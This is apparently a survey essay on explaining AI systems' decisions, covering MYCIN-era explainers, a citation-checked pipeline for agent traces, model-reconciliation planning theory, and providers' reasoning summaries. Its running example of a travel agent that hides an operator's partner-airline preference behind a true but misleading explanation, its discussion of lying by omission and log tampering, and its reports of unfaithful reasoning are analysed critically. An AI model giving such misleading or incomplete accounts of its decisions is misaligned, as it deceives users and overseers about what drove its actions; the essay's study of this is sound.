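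But this evidence also shows the weakness of the method. If experts work out their reasons afterwards, their explanations may be wrong about how they reached their decisions, even when the medical content is correct. The same can happen with a program. Suppose a typing error had changed the age limit in MYCIN's tetracycline rule from 8 to 18, and the program withheld the drug from a 16-year-old with kidney disease. An explainer like REX might find in its medical knowledge that tetracycline can be harmful in kidney disease, and give that as the reason. The medical statement would be true and the advice sound, but the explanation would be false, because the program had not used any information about the patient's kidneys. It would go on withholding the drug from healthy 16-year-olds. A replay would have shown the wrong age limit immediately.

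Wick distinguishes *world explanations*, which account for things such as how the heart works, from *decision explanations*, which account for the steps taken to solve a problem. The statement about kidneys is a good world explanation but a false decision explanation. It could still help a doctor deciding whether to prescribe tetracycline to this patient, because the doctor can check it against medical knowledge. An engineer looking for a fault or an investigator asking why the program refused the drug to other patients needs an accurate decision explanation.

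The traveller also needs a decision explanation. A reconstructive explainer given the £285 booking and a database of flights could truthfully report that this flight has more legroom and lands earlier than the £240 one. The traveller would probably assume that the program had chosen it for those reasons. Southwick holds that an explanation should leave users able to refute a conclusion as well as accept it. A list of the flight's merits would not reveal the partner preference, so the traveller could not challenge it.

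Reconstruction can still help find faults if the explainer fails to reach the system's conclusion. Wick suggests that trying to justify rules a system has learned from experience could expose exceptions the system had missed. In the tetracycline example, an explainer would find no medical reason to refuse the drug to a healthy 16-year-old, and that failure could prompt someone to check the rule. This works only if the explainer can report that it found no argument.

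Barzilay and colleagues had a different objection, that REX has to repeat much of the expert system's work. They tried a compromise in a program that recommended security measures for computer systems. A specialist in communication designed a separate set of concepts for the explanations, and the expert system filled in the details as it reasoned. The relation "prevents" connected five items in the expert system, including the locations of the defence and the damage, but in the explanation it connected only the defence and the damage, which is closer to how people talk. The program could then tell a user that a measure prevented illegal logins, which might otherwise allow someone to tamper with a data file.

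This keeps the explanation tied to what happened in a particular run. But the designer has to decide in advance what an explanation can mention. The security program also reasoned about likely methods of attack for each asset and location, using a relation that the explanation's concepts did not include. If that part of the reasoning was wrong, the explanation could not show the error.

### Building an explanation from cited evidence

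Language-model agents have no rule base to translate, and their traces can be far longer than a MYCIN consultation. One option is to give the whole trace to another language model and ask for an explanation. The result may be fluent, but the reader has no easy way to tell which statements come from the trace and which the model has added. In September 2026, Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, proposed a method that requires a citation for each finding before the explanation is written. It has six stages:

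1. Software converts the log into a standard series of steps. It labels each entry as a user query, tool input, tool output, reflection (a note the agent wrote to itself), error or final response. This separates what the agent wrote from what its tools returned.
2. The system divides the user's goal into requirements that someone could check one at a time. Some concern what the answer must contain, and others concern its form.
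3. At each step, a language model proposes which requirements the agent is treating as settled, judging by what it does next. This is the agent's *commitment*. The model also looks for evidence that each requirement has been met. *Internal* evidence comes from the agent's own notes and tool inputs, and *external* evidence comes from tool outputs and other feedback. Each proposal must include a pointer to an entry in the trace.
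4. Ordinary code checks the pointers. It discards any proposal that cites a missing entry or the wrong type of entry. An optional check also tests whether the cited text implies that the requirement has been met.
5. The code compares commitments with evidence, gives each requirement one of eight labels, and notes what has changed since the previous step. The result is a structured report.
6. A language model acting as narrator turns this report into a short explanation of each step and an overall summary. Its instructions restrict it to the contents of the report.

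The eight labels cover every combination of three yes-or-no questions:

| Does the agent act as if the requirement is settled? | Internal evidence? | External evidence? | Label | Do behaviour and evidence agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Fully grounded | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | No | Self grounded | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes | Externally grounded | Yes |
| No | No | No | Genuine gap | Yes |
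| Yes | No | No | Ungrounded | No |
| No | Yes | No | Missed internal evidence | No |
| No | No | Yes | Missed external evidence | No |
| No | Yes | Yes | Missed recognition | No |

A "genuine gap" counts as agreement because the agent has no evidence and does not act as if it had any, for example when it is still searching. The last three labels apply when the evidence is in the trace but the agent acts as if it were not, which is the opposite problem from "ungrounded".

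### The table applied to the flight booking

The traveller's request requires that the flight go to the right city, that the ticket be refundable, and that no other refundable ticket be cheaper. After the search, the program moves to buy the £285 ticket, which implies that it treats all three requirements as met. The search results show the destination and the refund terms, so the first two requirements are externally grounded if these points are absent from the program's own notes. The results do not support the third, because they include a refundable ticket at £240. If the notes also contain no claim that £285 is the lowest price, the third requirement is ungrounded.

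The narrator could then tell the traveller that the program had bought a £285 ticket although its search had found a refundable one for £240. The phrase "the best match" left this out.

If the program had written "this is the cheapest refundable fare" in its notes, that sentence would count as internal evidence. It would also pass the optional check, because it implies that the requirement has been met. The label would then change to "self grounded", which the table counts as agreement, even though the search results contradict the note. The method records whether a requirement has support but doesn't separately record evidence against it. A designer using these labels to find faults would therefore need to look at self-grounded requirements as well as the four types of mismatch.

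The wording of a requirement matters too. If the third one were "find the cheapest refundable fare", the search results would satisfy it, because they show the £240 ticket. The purchase could suggest that the program treated the search as complete, and the label would be "externally grounded". The report would then show no mismatch, even though the program had bought the wrong ticket.

None of these labels identifies the partner preference. The requirements come from the user's request, and the six types of log entry do not include the operator's instructions. Unless the program mentioned the preference in its notes, the narrator would have nothing to cite. The traveller might then conclude that the program had made a mistake, when it had followed a commercial instruction. The explanation would be true but would fail the test of misleading omission.

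### How well the method worked

Vineis and colleagues tested the method on 548 traces of three agents answering questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires tools such as web search, and HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents. The first agent alternated between reasoning and using tools, a design known as ReAct. The second repeatedly planned, acted and reflected. The third had produced the traces in TRAIL, an existing public collection. The researchers used the same small Gemini model for the pipeline and the simpler methods, so a stronger model could not account for the difference in results.

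When given a whole trace and asked for an explanation, the model failed to produce one in 99 cases (18.1%), even with up to 20 attempts for each. The pipeline had no failures. Some of this difference arose because the longest traces exceeded the input limit of a free Gemini plan, and a model with a higher limit would probably have failed less often. There were 40 failures on the ReAct agent's 116 GAIA traces but only one on its 100 HotpotQA traces.

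To find out whether the structured reports were accurate, the researchers had people annotate 32 traces using the same format. They then calculated a score:

*match with human annotation = requirements the report described correctly at each step ÷ all requirements the annotator recorded at each step*

If an annotator recorded three requirements at each of ten steps, a report that got 27 of the 30 entries right would score 0.9. An entry counted as right only if every part was correct, including the label and the supporting evidence.

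On the ReAct traces, the pipeline scored 0.904, while reports that the model wrote in one go scored 0.075. On the plan-and-act traces, the scores were 0.842 and 0.057. A report could describe an event correctly and still lose all credit for that entry by citing the wrong evidence, so the low scores do not mean that the reports written in one go were more than 90% false. Still, 74% of them scored zero, even though the model had received the same trace, list of requirements and format as the pipeline.

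The pipeline scored lower on the TRAIL traces, at 0.644. These traces consist mainly of the agent's reasoning and do not explicitly show its external tool calls. Vineis and colleagues do not explain the lower score, but the method depends on separating the agent's words from its tools' output, which may be harder when the log does not clearly distinguish them.

Human evaluators also preferred the pipeline's final explanations, rating 97% of them favourably overall, compared with 31% of those the model wrote directly from the trace. They judged 46% of the direct explanations outright unfaithful to the trace but 73% adequately complete. Many of the direct explanations therefore seemed to cover the important points while misdescribing what the agent had done.

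An automated judge gave favourable overall ratings to 83% of 23 of the direct explanations, while the human evaluators gave them to 22%. The judge did better at a narrower task. When asked to check explanations against the pipeline's structured report, it flagged 14 of the 16 that people had found unfaithful to the original trace. This suggests that a company checking explanations in large numbers should ask whether each one matches a reliable report, rather than whether it is a good explanation.

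However, the report itself has to be accurate. The researchers also gave the narrator reports that the model had written in one go. People judged 90% of the resulting explanations at least partly faithful to those reports, but only 48% adequately complete as accounts of what the agent had done. When the narrator used the pipeline's reports, they judged 94% adequately complete. The narrator mostly passed on what it received, including errors and gaps, so checking an explanation only against its source report would not reveal them.

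### Faithful to the trace, not to the model

These results come from question-answering tasks, which usually have clear requirements. An agent that negotiates a contract or manages a calendar may have a goal that is harder to divide into parts, and its user may change the goal along the way. The human evaluation was also small, with 32 traces from only 12 questions. The researchers did not test whether users make better decisions with these explanations, although the method is intended for users.

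A more basic limit is that the pipeline explains the trace, not the computation that produced it. The pipeline infers even the agent's commitment from its next action. When the travel program buys a ticket, the pipeline infers that the program regards the requirements as settled, but no one has observed a belief inside the model. If an answer came from a hint that the trace never mentions, the pipeline could still label it "self grounded", because the model's written argument would count as internal evidence.

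Giving the explainer access to the agent as well as the log could overcome part of this limit. In *Towards Engineering Explainable Autonomous Systems*, Winikoff compares the two designs for systems with several components. In his example, an investigator asks why a self-driving car didn't stop before hitting a pedestrian. The car's explanation is that another car was close behind and the self-driving car could not perform an alternative manoeuvre. The investigator asks about the second reason, much as a MYCIN user would type HOW, and eventually learns that the vision component had not recognised the pedestrian as human because packages obscured their body.

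An explainer that works only from a log can answer these questions if the log records enough about each component and the alternatives it considered. Such an explainer can also run separately from the car. An explainer with direct access could also run the vision component on altered versions of the image, or rerun the flight booking without the partner instruction.

Citations to a log are also unreliable if someone has altered the log. Winikoff treats the honesty of explanations as an unsolved problem and suggests encrypting the records or keeping them on separate hardware. Without such protection, a travel company could delete the £240 fare from the search results before the pipeline ran. Every citation in the explanation would still point to a genuine entry and pass the check, even though the record as a whole was false.

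## Fitting an explanation to what the listener already believes

A pipeline that explains an agent from its log gives every reader the same account, although readers differ in what they already know. In *Finding Uncommon Ground*, Spillner, Zargham and colleagues (2025) give the example of a household robot that puts a birthday cake on the patio because the cake has to stay cool until the party, it is too big for the fridge, and it is cool outside. If the owner asks why, the robot could report the last step of its reasoning, that the cake needed a cool place and would not fit in the fridge. This helps an owner who thought the cake would fit, but an owner who knew it wouldn't, and expected to find it in the hallway, needs to be told that it is cool outside.

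Spillner and colleagues call an explanation *introspective* if it draws only on the agent's own model, and *extrospective* if it also draws on what the agent knows about the listener. The robot they propose would record which facts its owner had stated, seen or relied on before, and would mention the fact the owner seemed least likely to know. Owners who had missed different facts would therefore hear different explanations, both true. Wallis and Shortliffe had adjusted explanations to a user's general expertise, whereas this method adjusts them to the particular fact each person has missed.

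### Two models of one agent

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, put a similar idea into mathematical form. In *model reconciliation*, an agent explains a plan by correcting the listener's picture of the agent until the plan makes sense. The theory uses these terms:

- *A* is the agent's model. It contains the starting situation, the goal, and what each action requires, changes and costs.
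- *L* is the listener's model of the agent, which contains the same kinds of statement as the listener believes them to be.
- *p* is a plan, a sequence of actions.
- *cost(p, A)* is the total cost of the plan's actions according to *A*, or infinity if the plan would fail to reach the goal.
- *best(A)* is the cost of the cheapest plan that reaches the goal according to *A*.

A plan is *optimal* in a model if no other plan reaches the goal more cheaply there. The theory assumes that the agent has chosen a plan that is optimal in its own model, so *cost(p, A) = best(A)*. The plan needs explaining if it is not optimal in *L*, because the listener can then think of one that looks better. An explanation, *E*, is a set of corrections to *L* that meets two conditions:

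1. **Optimality:** *cost(p, L + E) = best(L + E)*
2. **Truth:** *E ⊆ differences(A, L)*

Here *L + E* is the listener's model after the corrections. The optimality condition requires the plan to be the best, or tied for best, in that corrected model. The truth condition requires every correction to be one of the differences between the two models, so a correction can only add a statement that *A* contains or remove one that *A* doesn't.

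Two listeners with different misunderstandings need different corrections, but all the corrections come from the same *A*, so the two explanations cannot contradict each other unless *A* contradicts itself. The theory doesn't require the listener to approve of the plan, because *L* describes how the listener thinks the agent decides. A traveller could understand exactly why the travel program bought the £285 ticket and still object to it.

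### The robot that tucks in its arm

The book by Sreedharan and colleagues applies this to Fetch, a mobile robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its body before it moves, because it might otherwise topple. Fetch has to carry a block from one place to another, and its plan has four actions: pick up the block, tuck (which also lowers the body), move, and put the block down. If every action has a cost of 1, the plan has a cost of 4.

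A person watching the robot expects it to pick up the block, move and put it down, at a cost of 3. This observer is missing three facts:

- Moving requires a tucked arm.
- Moving requires a lowered body.
- Tucking the arm also lowers the body.

The robot only has to mention the tucked arm. In the observer's corrected model, the three-action plan would fail, and the robot's plan is the cheapest that works. The book defines four types of explanation, which differ in how many of the missing facts they include:

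| Type | What it contains | Corrections for Fetch | Does it always make the plan optimal for the listener? | Does it survive whatever else the listener learns about *A*? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model patch | Every difference between the models | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Plan patch | Every difference about the actions in the plan | 3 | No | No |
| Minimally complete | The fewest corrections that make the plan optimal | 1 | Yes | No |
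| Minimally monotonic | The fewest corrections that keep the plan optimal after any further true corrections | 2 | Yes | Yes |

A plan patch can fail because it ignores actions that the listener expected but the agent did not take. If the listener believed that Fetch could throw the block to its destination, a plan patch would not correct that belief, because throwing is not in the plan. In the book's example, all three differences concern moving or tucking, so the plan patch and the model patch are the same.

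The one-fact explanation stops working if the observer later learns that the robot must also lower its body. The observer still doesn't know that tucking does this, and so expects a separate crouching action and a total cost of 5. Although everything the observer has heard is true, the robot's four-action plan would now fail in the observer's model, which makes its cost infinite.

With the minimally monotonic explanation in the book, the observer learns instead that moving requires a lowered body and that tucking lowers it. The robot's plan then costs 4, the same as a plan that crouches instead of tucking. If the observer later learns that the arm must also be tucked, the crouching plan no longer works, and the robot's plan still costs 4.

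### When the listener learns more

The same thing can happen with a flight booking. Suppose the operator's instructions in effect add £50 to the price of every non-partner flight when the program ranks its results. The traveller doesn't know this and has never heard of the £240 flight, which is with a non-partner airline. But the traveller has seen another non-partner airline advertise a refundable flight at £260, and asks why the program didn't book that one. The £260 flight had sold out.

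The program can give either of two true explanations, each with a single correction. It can say that the £260 flight had sold out, or that it treats non-partner flights as £50 dearer than they are. Some months later, an investigator's report reveals the £240 flight. The table gives the cost of each flight in the traveller's model of the program:

| What the traveller has heard | £240 flight | £260 flight | £285 flight | Is the £285 flight optimal? |
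|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | Unknown | £260 | £285 | No |
| The £260 flight had sold out | Unknown | Unavailable | £285 | Yes |
| The same, then the report | £240 | Unavailable | £285 | No |
| Non-partner flights count as £50 dearer | Unknown | £310 | £285 | Yes |
| The same, then the report | £290 | £310 | £285 | Yes |

Both explanations are minimally complete, but only the one about partner airlines is monotonic. The other is true but fails the test of misleading omission. Monotonicity is close to a formal version of that test, because it guarantees that nothing else in the agent's model can overturn the conclusion that this was the agent's best option. It doesn't guarantee other conclusions, so a traveller who assumed that the program had searched every airline could still be wrong.

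A program that looked only for the shortest explanation could choose either of these, but a travel company would have a commercial reason to prefer the one about the sold-out flight. Listeners may also prefer one of two equally short explanations, since people value explanations differently even when the theory ranks them the same, according to *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020).

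The problem can also arise without an investigator. When an agent explains several plans to the same person, a fact in one minimally complete explanation can invalidate an earlier explanation. The same may happen when two customers compare what the program told them. Monotonic explanations can be combined safely because each one stays valid whatever other true facts the listener learns about the agent's model.

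Monotonic explanations need not be much longer than minimally complete ones. In *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2021) computed both for 12 standard planning problems, creating the listener's model by randomly deleting parts of the agent's. The two explanations were the same length in eight problems. In the other four, which involved stacking blocks, the monotonic explanation needed three to five corrections instead of two or three, out of ten differences between the models. However, monotonic explanations could take much longer to find. For the four problems about a rover, finding one took between 34 and 63 minutes, compared with less than two minutes for the minimally complete explanation.

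### How people give and use these explanations

The book also summarises two user studies from a later paper by Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, which has the same main title as the 2017 paper. Both studies simulated a robot searching a damaged building while a human commander outside relied on an outdated map.

In the first study, 22 people played the robot. Each saw the accurate map and the commander's map, and explained 12 routes by marking changes on the commander's copy. Twelve people were told to show that each route was correct and optimal, and they mostly marked every difference, which amounts to a model patch. The other ten were also told to use as little information as possible, and most of their explanations were minimally complete. The researchers had wrongly predicted that people would leave out irrelevant details without prompting. The study is weaker evidence that people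 naturally explain plans by correcting a listener's model, because the participants were told to mark changes on the map. Many also added written comments, some of which compared the route's cost with that of the alternatives.

In the second study, 27 people played the commander. On each of 12 maps, the robot proposed a route and the player judged whether it was optimal or merely workable. Players gained 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 each time they asked for an explanation. A player who asked about an optimal route received one of three explanations at random: a model patch, a plan patch or a minimally complete explanation. Players who asked usually answered correctly, and could generally tell when a plan patch had shown only that a route was workable.

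The theory was less successful at predicting when people would ask for an explanation. Players asked for one about a third of the time even when the route was optimal on their own map. When it was not, which should have puzzled them, they asked only about 60% of the time. Chakraborti and colleagues think the most likely reason is that people cannot always work out the best plan, although the theory assumes they can. An agent that explains itself only on request will therefore leave some mistaken listeners uncorrected.

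Neither study included monotonic explanations. The advantage of these explanations is a mathematical result, and the studies do not show whether people find them harder to follow than shorter ones, or whether people notice when a later fact undermines a shorter explanation.

### Lies and silence

In this framework, a lie is a correction that is false of the agent's model. Suppose that, after the investigator's report, the program told the traveller that the £240 flight had also sold out. If the traveller believed it, the £285 flight would again look like the cheapest available, so the lie would meet the optimality condition just as a true explanation would. Only the truth condition rules out the lie, so a system built only to make its plans look optimal would have nothing to prevent it from lying.

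The definition concerns the agent's model, which may be wrong about the world. If a fault in the airline's data had led the program to record the £240 flight as sold out, the same statement would be a mistake, not a lie. A designer who compared the explanation with the internal record would find that they agreed.

An explanation can meet the two conditions and still mislead by leaving something out. In one example from a 2021 paper by Sreedharan and colleagues, a robot asks its commander whether she knows that a path has collapsed. She does, so the robot's plan already looks optimal to her and the robot explains nothing further. The researchers acknowledge that using a listener's lack of knowledge to shorten an explanation could count as lying by omission.

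A traveller who knew only of the £285 flight would already consider that booking optimal. An explanation with no corrections would then meet both conditions, so the travel program would not have to say anything. A monotonic explanation would still have to mention the preference for partner airlines, because the traveller might later find out about the £240 flight.

### Guessing what the listener believes

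In 2017, Chakraborti and colleagues assumed that the agent had the listener's model in the same formal language as its own. The 2021 paper acknowledges that there is "no PDDL inside the human's head" (PDDL is the language in which planning researchers write such models). In practice, the agent has to guess *L*. A wrong guess can lead it to leave out the one fact the listener needs, although the explanation can still be true because its truth depends only on *A*. The robot with the birthday cake would make this mistake if it explained the fridge's size to someone who had already measured it.

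One solution is to find an explanation that makes the plan optimal in every model the listener might have, which Sreedharan and colleagues call a *conformant* explanation. If the agent is unsure about four of the listener's beliefs, and each could be true or false, there are 2⁴ = 16 possible models. A conformant explanation may tell people things they already know, which can annoy them and may reduce their trust.

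The same method can produce a single explanation for several people. In another of the paper's examples, a search robot must collect tools from a colleague inside a building before surveying a room. The colleague and the commander outside have different mistaken beliefs about which corridors are passable, so each expects a different route. The robot gives both the same three corrections, although the commander needs only two. The paper recommends a shared explanation partly because separate ones, each computed for one teammate, may not work for the group as a whole and may cause confusion. It also notes that tailoring the explanation to each person may sometimes work better, depending on the task and the team.

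More recent systems use language models to guess what the listener has misunderstood. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) points out that people who need a robot's help don't want to describe everything they believe about it first. Its system gives a language model the user's question and the robot's data, and has it predict where the user's understanding differs from the robot's. Ordinary chatbots do something similar without a separate model of the user. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) gives the example of a model that takes into account a user's earlier remark about being unfamiliar with gravitational waves. This is convenient, but the designer has no written *L* to inspect when an explanation omits something important.

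The mistake may also be the agent's. *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (2025) lets either the human or the robot start a conversation to correct the other, because neither is likely to begin with a complete picture of the task. Spillner and colleagues similarly allow for an owner who knows that the cake doesn't fit in the fridge but thinks it shouldn't be put on a patio. Correcting the owner's beliefs wouldn't settle that disagreement, and the owner would probably want to change the robot's rule.

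### When the agent has no explicit model

The listener and the agent may not share a vocabulary. Fetch's model uses concepts that people understand, such as "tucked" and "crouched", but many systems that learn from data develop internal representations with no obvious translation. Sreedharan and colleagues discuss methods that translate a system's behaviour into familiar terms by building a simpler model of it. One method, LIME, fits a simple formula to the system's behaviour around a single decision. The book treats LIME as a special case of model reconciliation in which the listener starts with an empty model. But the listener then learns about the simpler model, so a correction that is true of it can still be false of the system it approximates.

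The difficulty is greater for an agent built on a language model, because it has no explicit planning model. The flight example uses an invented figure of £50 to make the costs easy to calculate. A real instruction might only be to prioritise partner airlines, and its effect could vary from one run to the next. The truth condition would then have no written *A* to refer to, and a correction based on repeated test bookings would be only as reliable as the tests.

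Some researchers avoid the problem by keeping a conventional planner and using language models for the conversation. Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, built a system in which several language-model agents answer a user's questions about a planner's proposals. They applied it to conflicts between the user's goals and compared it with a fixed-template interface. The language model may still misstate the planner's model, but a designer can check each answer against that model, which is not possible with the travel program because it has no such planner.

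Even with an explicit model, it may be impossible to calculate the best plan. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) deals with systems that combine discrete choices with continuous quantities, such as a machine that switches between modes while its temperature changes. No algorithm can find optimal plans for all such systems, and the paper questions whether an explanation needs an optimal plan.

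A less demanding version of the theory requires only that the plan beat the alternatives the listener names. This suits a traveller who asks "Why not the £260 flight?" and usually makes the explanation shorter. But it also makes omissions easier, because the traveller cannot name a flight they have never heard of.

### One account for everyone

Spillner and colleagues intended their proposal for the home, where one person uses the same device for years. They argue that other fields, such as medicine and law, may need introspective explanations that are consistent across users or represent the system's reasoning completely. If a system refuses two patients the same treatment, they may compare their explanations, and a court may compare both with the hospital's. If each explanation contains only what its listener was missing, the patients may reasonably suspect that the system applied different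 rules to them.

In model reconciliation, a complete account for everyone would be the whole of *A*, which an agent would have to tell someone who knew nothing about it. A patient might not be able to read it, or to find the part that decided their case. A hospital could publish the complete account and also give each patient a short explanation that is monotonic with respect to it. If a patient later read the complete account, or hired someone to read it, nothing in it would make the system's decision inexplicable again.

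## What users are shown and what it does to their judgement

Users can check a short explanation against a complete account only if someone publishes the complete account. For an agent built on a language model, the chain of thought is the closest thing to a complete account that most people could read. The main providers do not release it and instead show users a shortened version, called a *reasoning summary*.

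### What the providers release

If the travel company rents its program's language model from a provider, the provider decides how much of the model's reasoning the company receives, and the company decides how much of that to show the traveller.

According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers, no setting returns Claude's raw chain of thought. Developers can instead get a summary written by a different model. The model that did the reasoning never receives this summary, so it cannot correct mistakes in it. On recent models such as Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, developers get the summary only if they ask for it.

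Some of these models also write *progress updates* as they work, describing what they have just found and what they will do next. In the guide's example, a coding agent reports that a program never renews an expired login token and that it is about to fix the file. The model may skip updates, and it writes fewer during long chains of tool calls, when users have the most to keep track of. If the developer has also turned on reasoning summaries, the software cannot distinguish them from progress updates, so users may not know whether they are reading a summary of the model's reasoning or a message written for them.

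OpenAI also gives developers a summary only on request. *Reasoning models*, an OpenAI guide that covers GPT-5.5, includes a sample in which a model asked for the capital of France considers adding a hint of Paris's charm and then answers in six words. Nothing in the summary would help a user check the answer. Google does the same for its Gemini 3 and 2.5 models. It charges developers for the full reasoning but returns only summaries, which it recommends reading when a model gives an unexpected response.

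The travel company's engineers are therefore in much the same position as its customers. They have to repair the program, but their internal explanation of a bad booking may depend on a summary that another company's model wrote.

### Why the original stays hidden

OpenAI hid the chain of thought of its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024. Willison quotes the company's explanation in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*. OpenAI wanted to be able to monitor the reasoning for signs that the model was manipulating users. For that to work, the model had to write freely, so OpenAI would not train the reasoning to comply with its policies. It therefore did not want users to see the reasoning. It also mentioned user experience and competitive advantage.

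The need for unedited reasoning does not by itself justify hiding it, because a company could show users the text without training the model on their reactions. The stronger argument is that customer complaints about strange or offensive passages would give the company a reason to start cleaning them up.

Companies that run OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models can read the raw chain of thought, which OpenAI intends for analysis and safety research. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* tells these companies not to show it to users, because it may contain harmful content or reveal things they did not mean to disclose, such as the rules in their instructions to the model. OpenAI recommends showing a summary instead, as in its own products, where the summarising model also blocks harmful content.

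The travel program's preference for partner airlines is one of those rules. Companies have good reasons to keep some instructions private, such as security checks that a fraudster could exploit. But the traveller most needs to know about the partner preference, and the CMA tells businesses to disclose how they rank results. If a summary leaves out the operator's rules, the company has to disclose how it ranks results separately.

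Providers also want to prevent copying. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* explains that a competitor can train a smaller, cheaper model on a stronger model's reasoning, a process called distillation. Access has narrowed as this concern has grown. According to Anthropic's *extended thinking*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 still returned its full reasoning in October 2025, and customers who needed the same from Claude 4 models could contact the sales team.

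*Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri et al., 2025) provides some evidence that raw chains of thought are worth protecting. Bhambri and colleagues trained models on four kinds of reasoning: DeepSeek-R1's raw chains of thought, summaries of them, explanations written afterwards, and correct reasoning generated by an algorithm. They also asked people to rate each kind. The raw chains of thought produced the most accurate models, but readers rated them the least predictable, comprehensible and faithful, and the most demanding and frustrating to read. Readers found the algorithm's reasoning clearest, but it improved the models least.

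A competitor would therefore gain more from the original reasoning than from a summary, while many readers would find the summary easier to follow. An easier summary is not necessarily more accurate, and readers' ratings of faithfulness measure only plausibility. Some users also want to inspect the original despite the effort. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) surveyed nine experienced users of reasoning models, and eight said they reviewed the reasoning sometimes or often.

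### How summaries differ from the reasoning

*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) reports that hidden reasoning was more detailed than the providers' summaries of it. A summary has to leave things out, but leaving out an expression of doubt can change what the reader does. Suppose the travel program wrote "I think this fare is refundable, but I haven't checked", and the summary became "This fare is refundable". The traveller would have no reason to read the ticket's conditions before paying. Even if the fare is refundable, the summary would fail the test of truth because it misreports how sure the program was. A summary that described only how the program laid out its reply would contain nothing false, but it would fail the test of misleading omission if the traveller took it for an account of how the program chose the flight.

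Sometimes there is no summary. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) describes an experiment in which OpenAI models assessed cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Under three sets of instructions, the summary was empty in 50%, 20% and 7% of cases. The models still used an average of 1,700 to 3,500 tokens (words or parts of words) on hidden reasoning, so an empty summary did not mean that a model had answered without reasoning.

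Missing summaries have been a particular problem for agents, because they depend on tools. A reply on OpenAI's behalf in *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a thread on the company's developer forum, acknowledged that the older o3 models sometimes omitted the summary, especially when a request included tools. OpenAI had already improved the process for GPT-5 models.

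Even a perfect summary would leave out whatever the chain of thought leaves out. The final answer may omit more. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that 55.4% of answers influenced by a hint did not acknowledge the hint, although the reasoning did.

### What a display of thinking does to trust

Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026), in *Watching AI Think*, tested how visible thinking changes people's opinion of a chatbot. They asked 234 people to describe a habit they wanted to improve and a recent situation that had stirred difficult feelings. The chatbot, which used GPT-4o, replied to each description with short advice. For 77 participants, it first spent five seconds displaying a statement about its aim of being supportive and non-judgemental. For another 80, the statement emphasised expertise and reliable knowledge. The remaining 77 saw only the advice.

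The researchers produced the statements with a separate prompt and used the same advice prompt for all three groups, so the statements did not record how the chatbot arrived at its advice. Even so, people who saw the expertise statements rated the chatbot 72 out of 100 for understanding and trust, compared with 62 among those who saw no thinking, a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. The supportive statements had a slightly larger effect on emotional responsiveness, which was rated 49 with them and 35 without any thinking. They also made the chatbot seem warmer, at 4.7 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.0. Ratings of competence did not differ significantly.

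One participant said the display confirmed that the chatbot's information came from sources it considered reliable, although the displayed statement played no part in producing the advice. Some of the effect may have come from the five-second pause, which the third group did not have. Several participants liked that the chatbot seemed to take time over their problem. The study measured participants' opinions, not whether they followed the advice, and only one of the four questions behind the "understanding and trust" score was directly about trust.

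Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, theorise how such impressions might lead people to defer to a machine. Text such as "I initially assumed X, but on reflection Y" resembles a person deliberating, so readers come to see the system as able to make judgements. A random stranger can make judgements too, but most people would not let one calculate a drug dose. To defer to the system, readers must also believe that it knows more than they do, and decades of publicity about machines outperforming experts have encouraged that belief.

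This is an argument, not an experimental result. Lack and colleagues conclude that people should be actively discouraged from asking models for reasons, though they do not claim that a chain of thought always increases deference. They contrast a chatbot with a washing machine that predicts when it will finish. The owner can compare each prediction with the actual time and soon learns how far to trust it, but someone who reads a chatbot's reasons has nothing to compare them with.

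Their recommendation makes sense for a general statement such as "I weighed your needs carefully", which the traveller cannot check. It makes less sense for the statement that the search found a refundable flight at £240, because the traveller can look for that flight and would have little basis for a complaint without the information. The washing machine example suggests a better rule, which is to give users facts they can compare with what happens.

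### Whether explanations improve decisions

Higher trust is useful only if the system is trustworthy. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), which reviews earlier experiments, separates trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour. *Over-reliance* means following a system when it is wrong. People can also rely on a system too little by rejecting good advice, so an explanation improves their judgement only if it helps them tell when the system is right and when it is wrong.

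The experiments in that review show that explanations often fail to do this. Explanations can make people follow advice more often without improving the decisions that person and machine reach together. Access to sources may help people spot wrong answers, but citations can raise trust even when they barely support the claim. *Cognitive forcing*, which makes people think before they accept advice (for example, by asking for their own answer first), can reduce over-reliance. But it takes more effort, and the value of an explanation depends partly on how much effort it takes to use.

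An explanation can also lower users' trust in a system without measurably changing how much they rely on it. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface that links the claims in a language model's answers about research papers to the evidence for them. The 26 participants used both this interface and a simpler one. The more detailed interface moderately lowered their trust in the model (effect size 0.44) but did not significantly change their reliance on it or their confidence. With so few participants, the study could have missed a modest change in reliance. Participants may also have trusted the model less but felt safer using it because the interface seemed transparent.

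Showing people the full reasoning does not solve the problem, because they tend to misread it. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) experimentally changed the text to measure which steps influenced later ones, then asked people to identify the influential step. Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Even on questions where participants largely agreed, the majority answer was right only 42% of the time. People therefore found a story in the text that made sense to them, and often to other readers, but usually did not match what the model had done.

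The traveller could make the same mistake with the booking. If the chain of thought mentioned the departure time, the baggage allowance and partner airlines, the traveller might reasonably assume that the departure time decided the choice, because it would for many people, even if the partner instruction had decided it.

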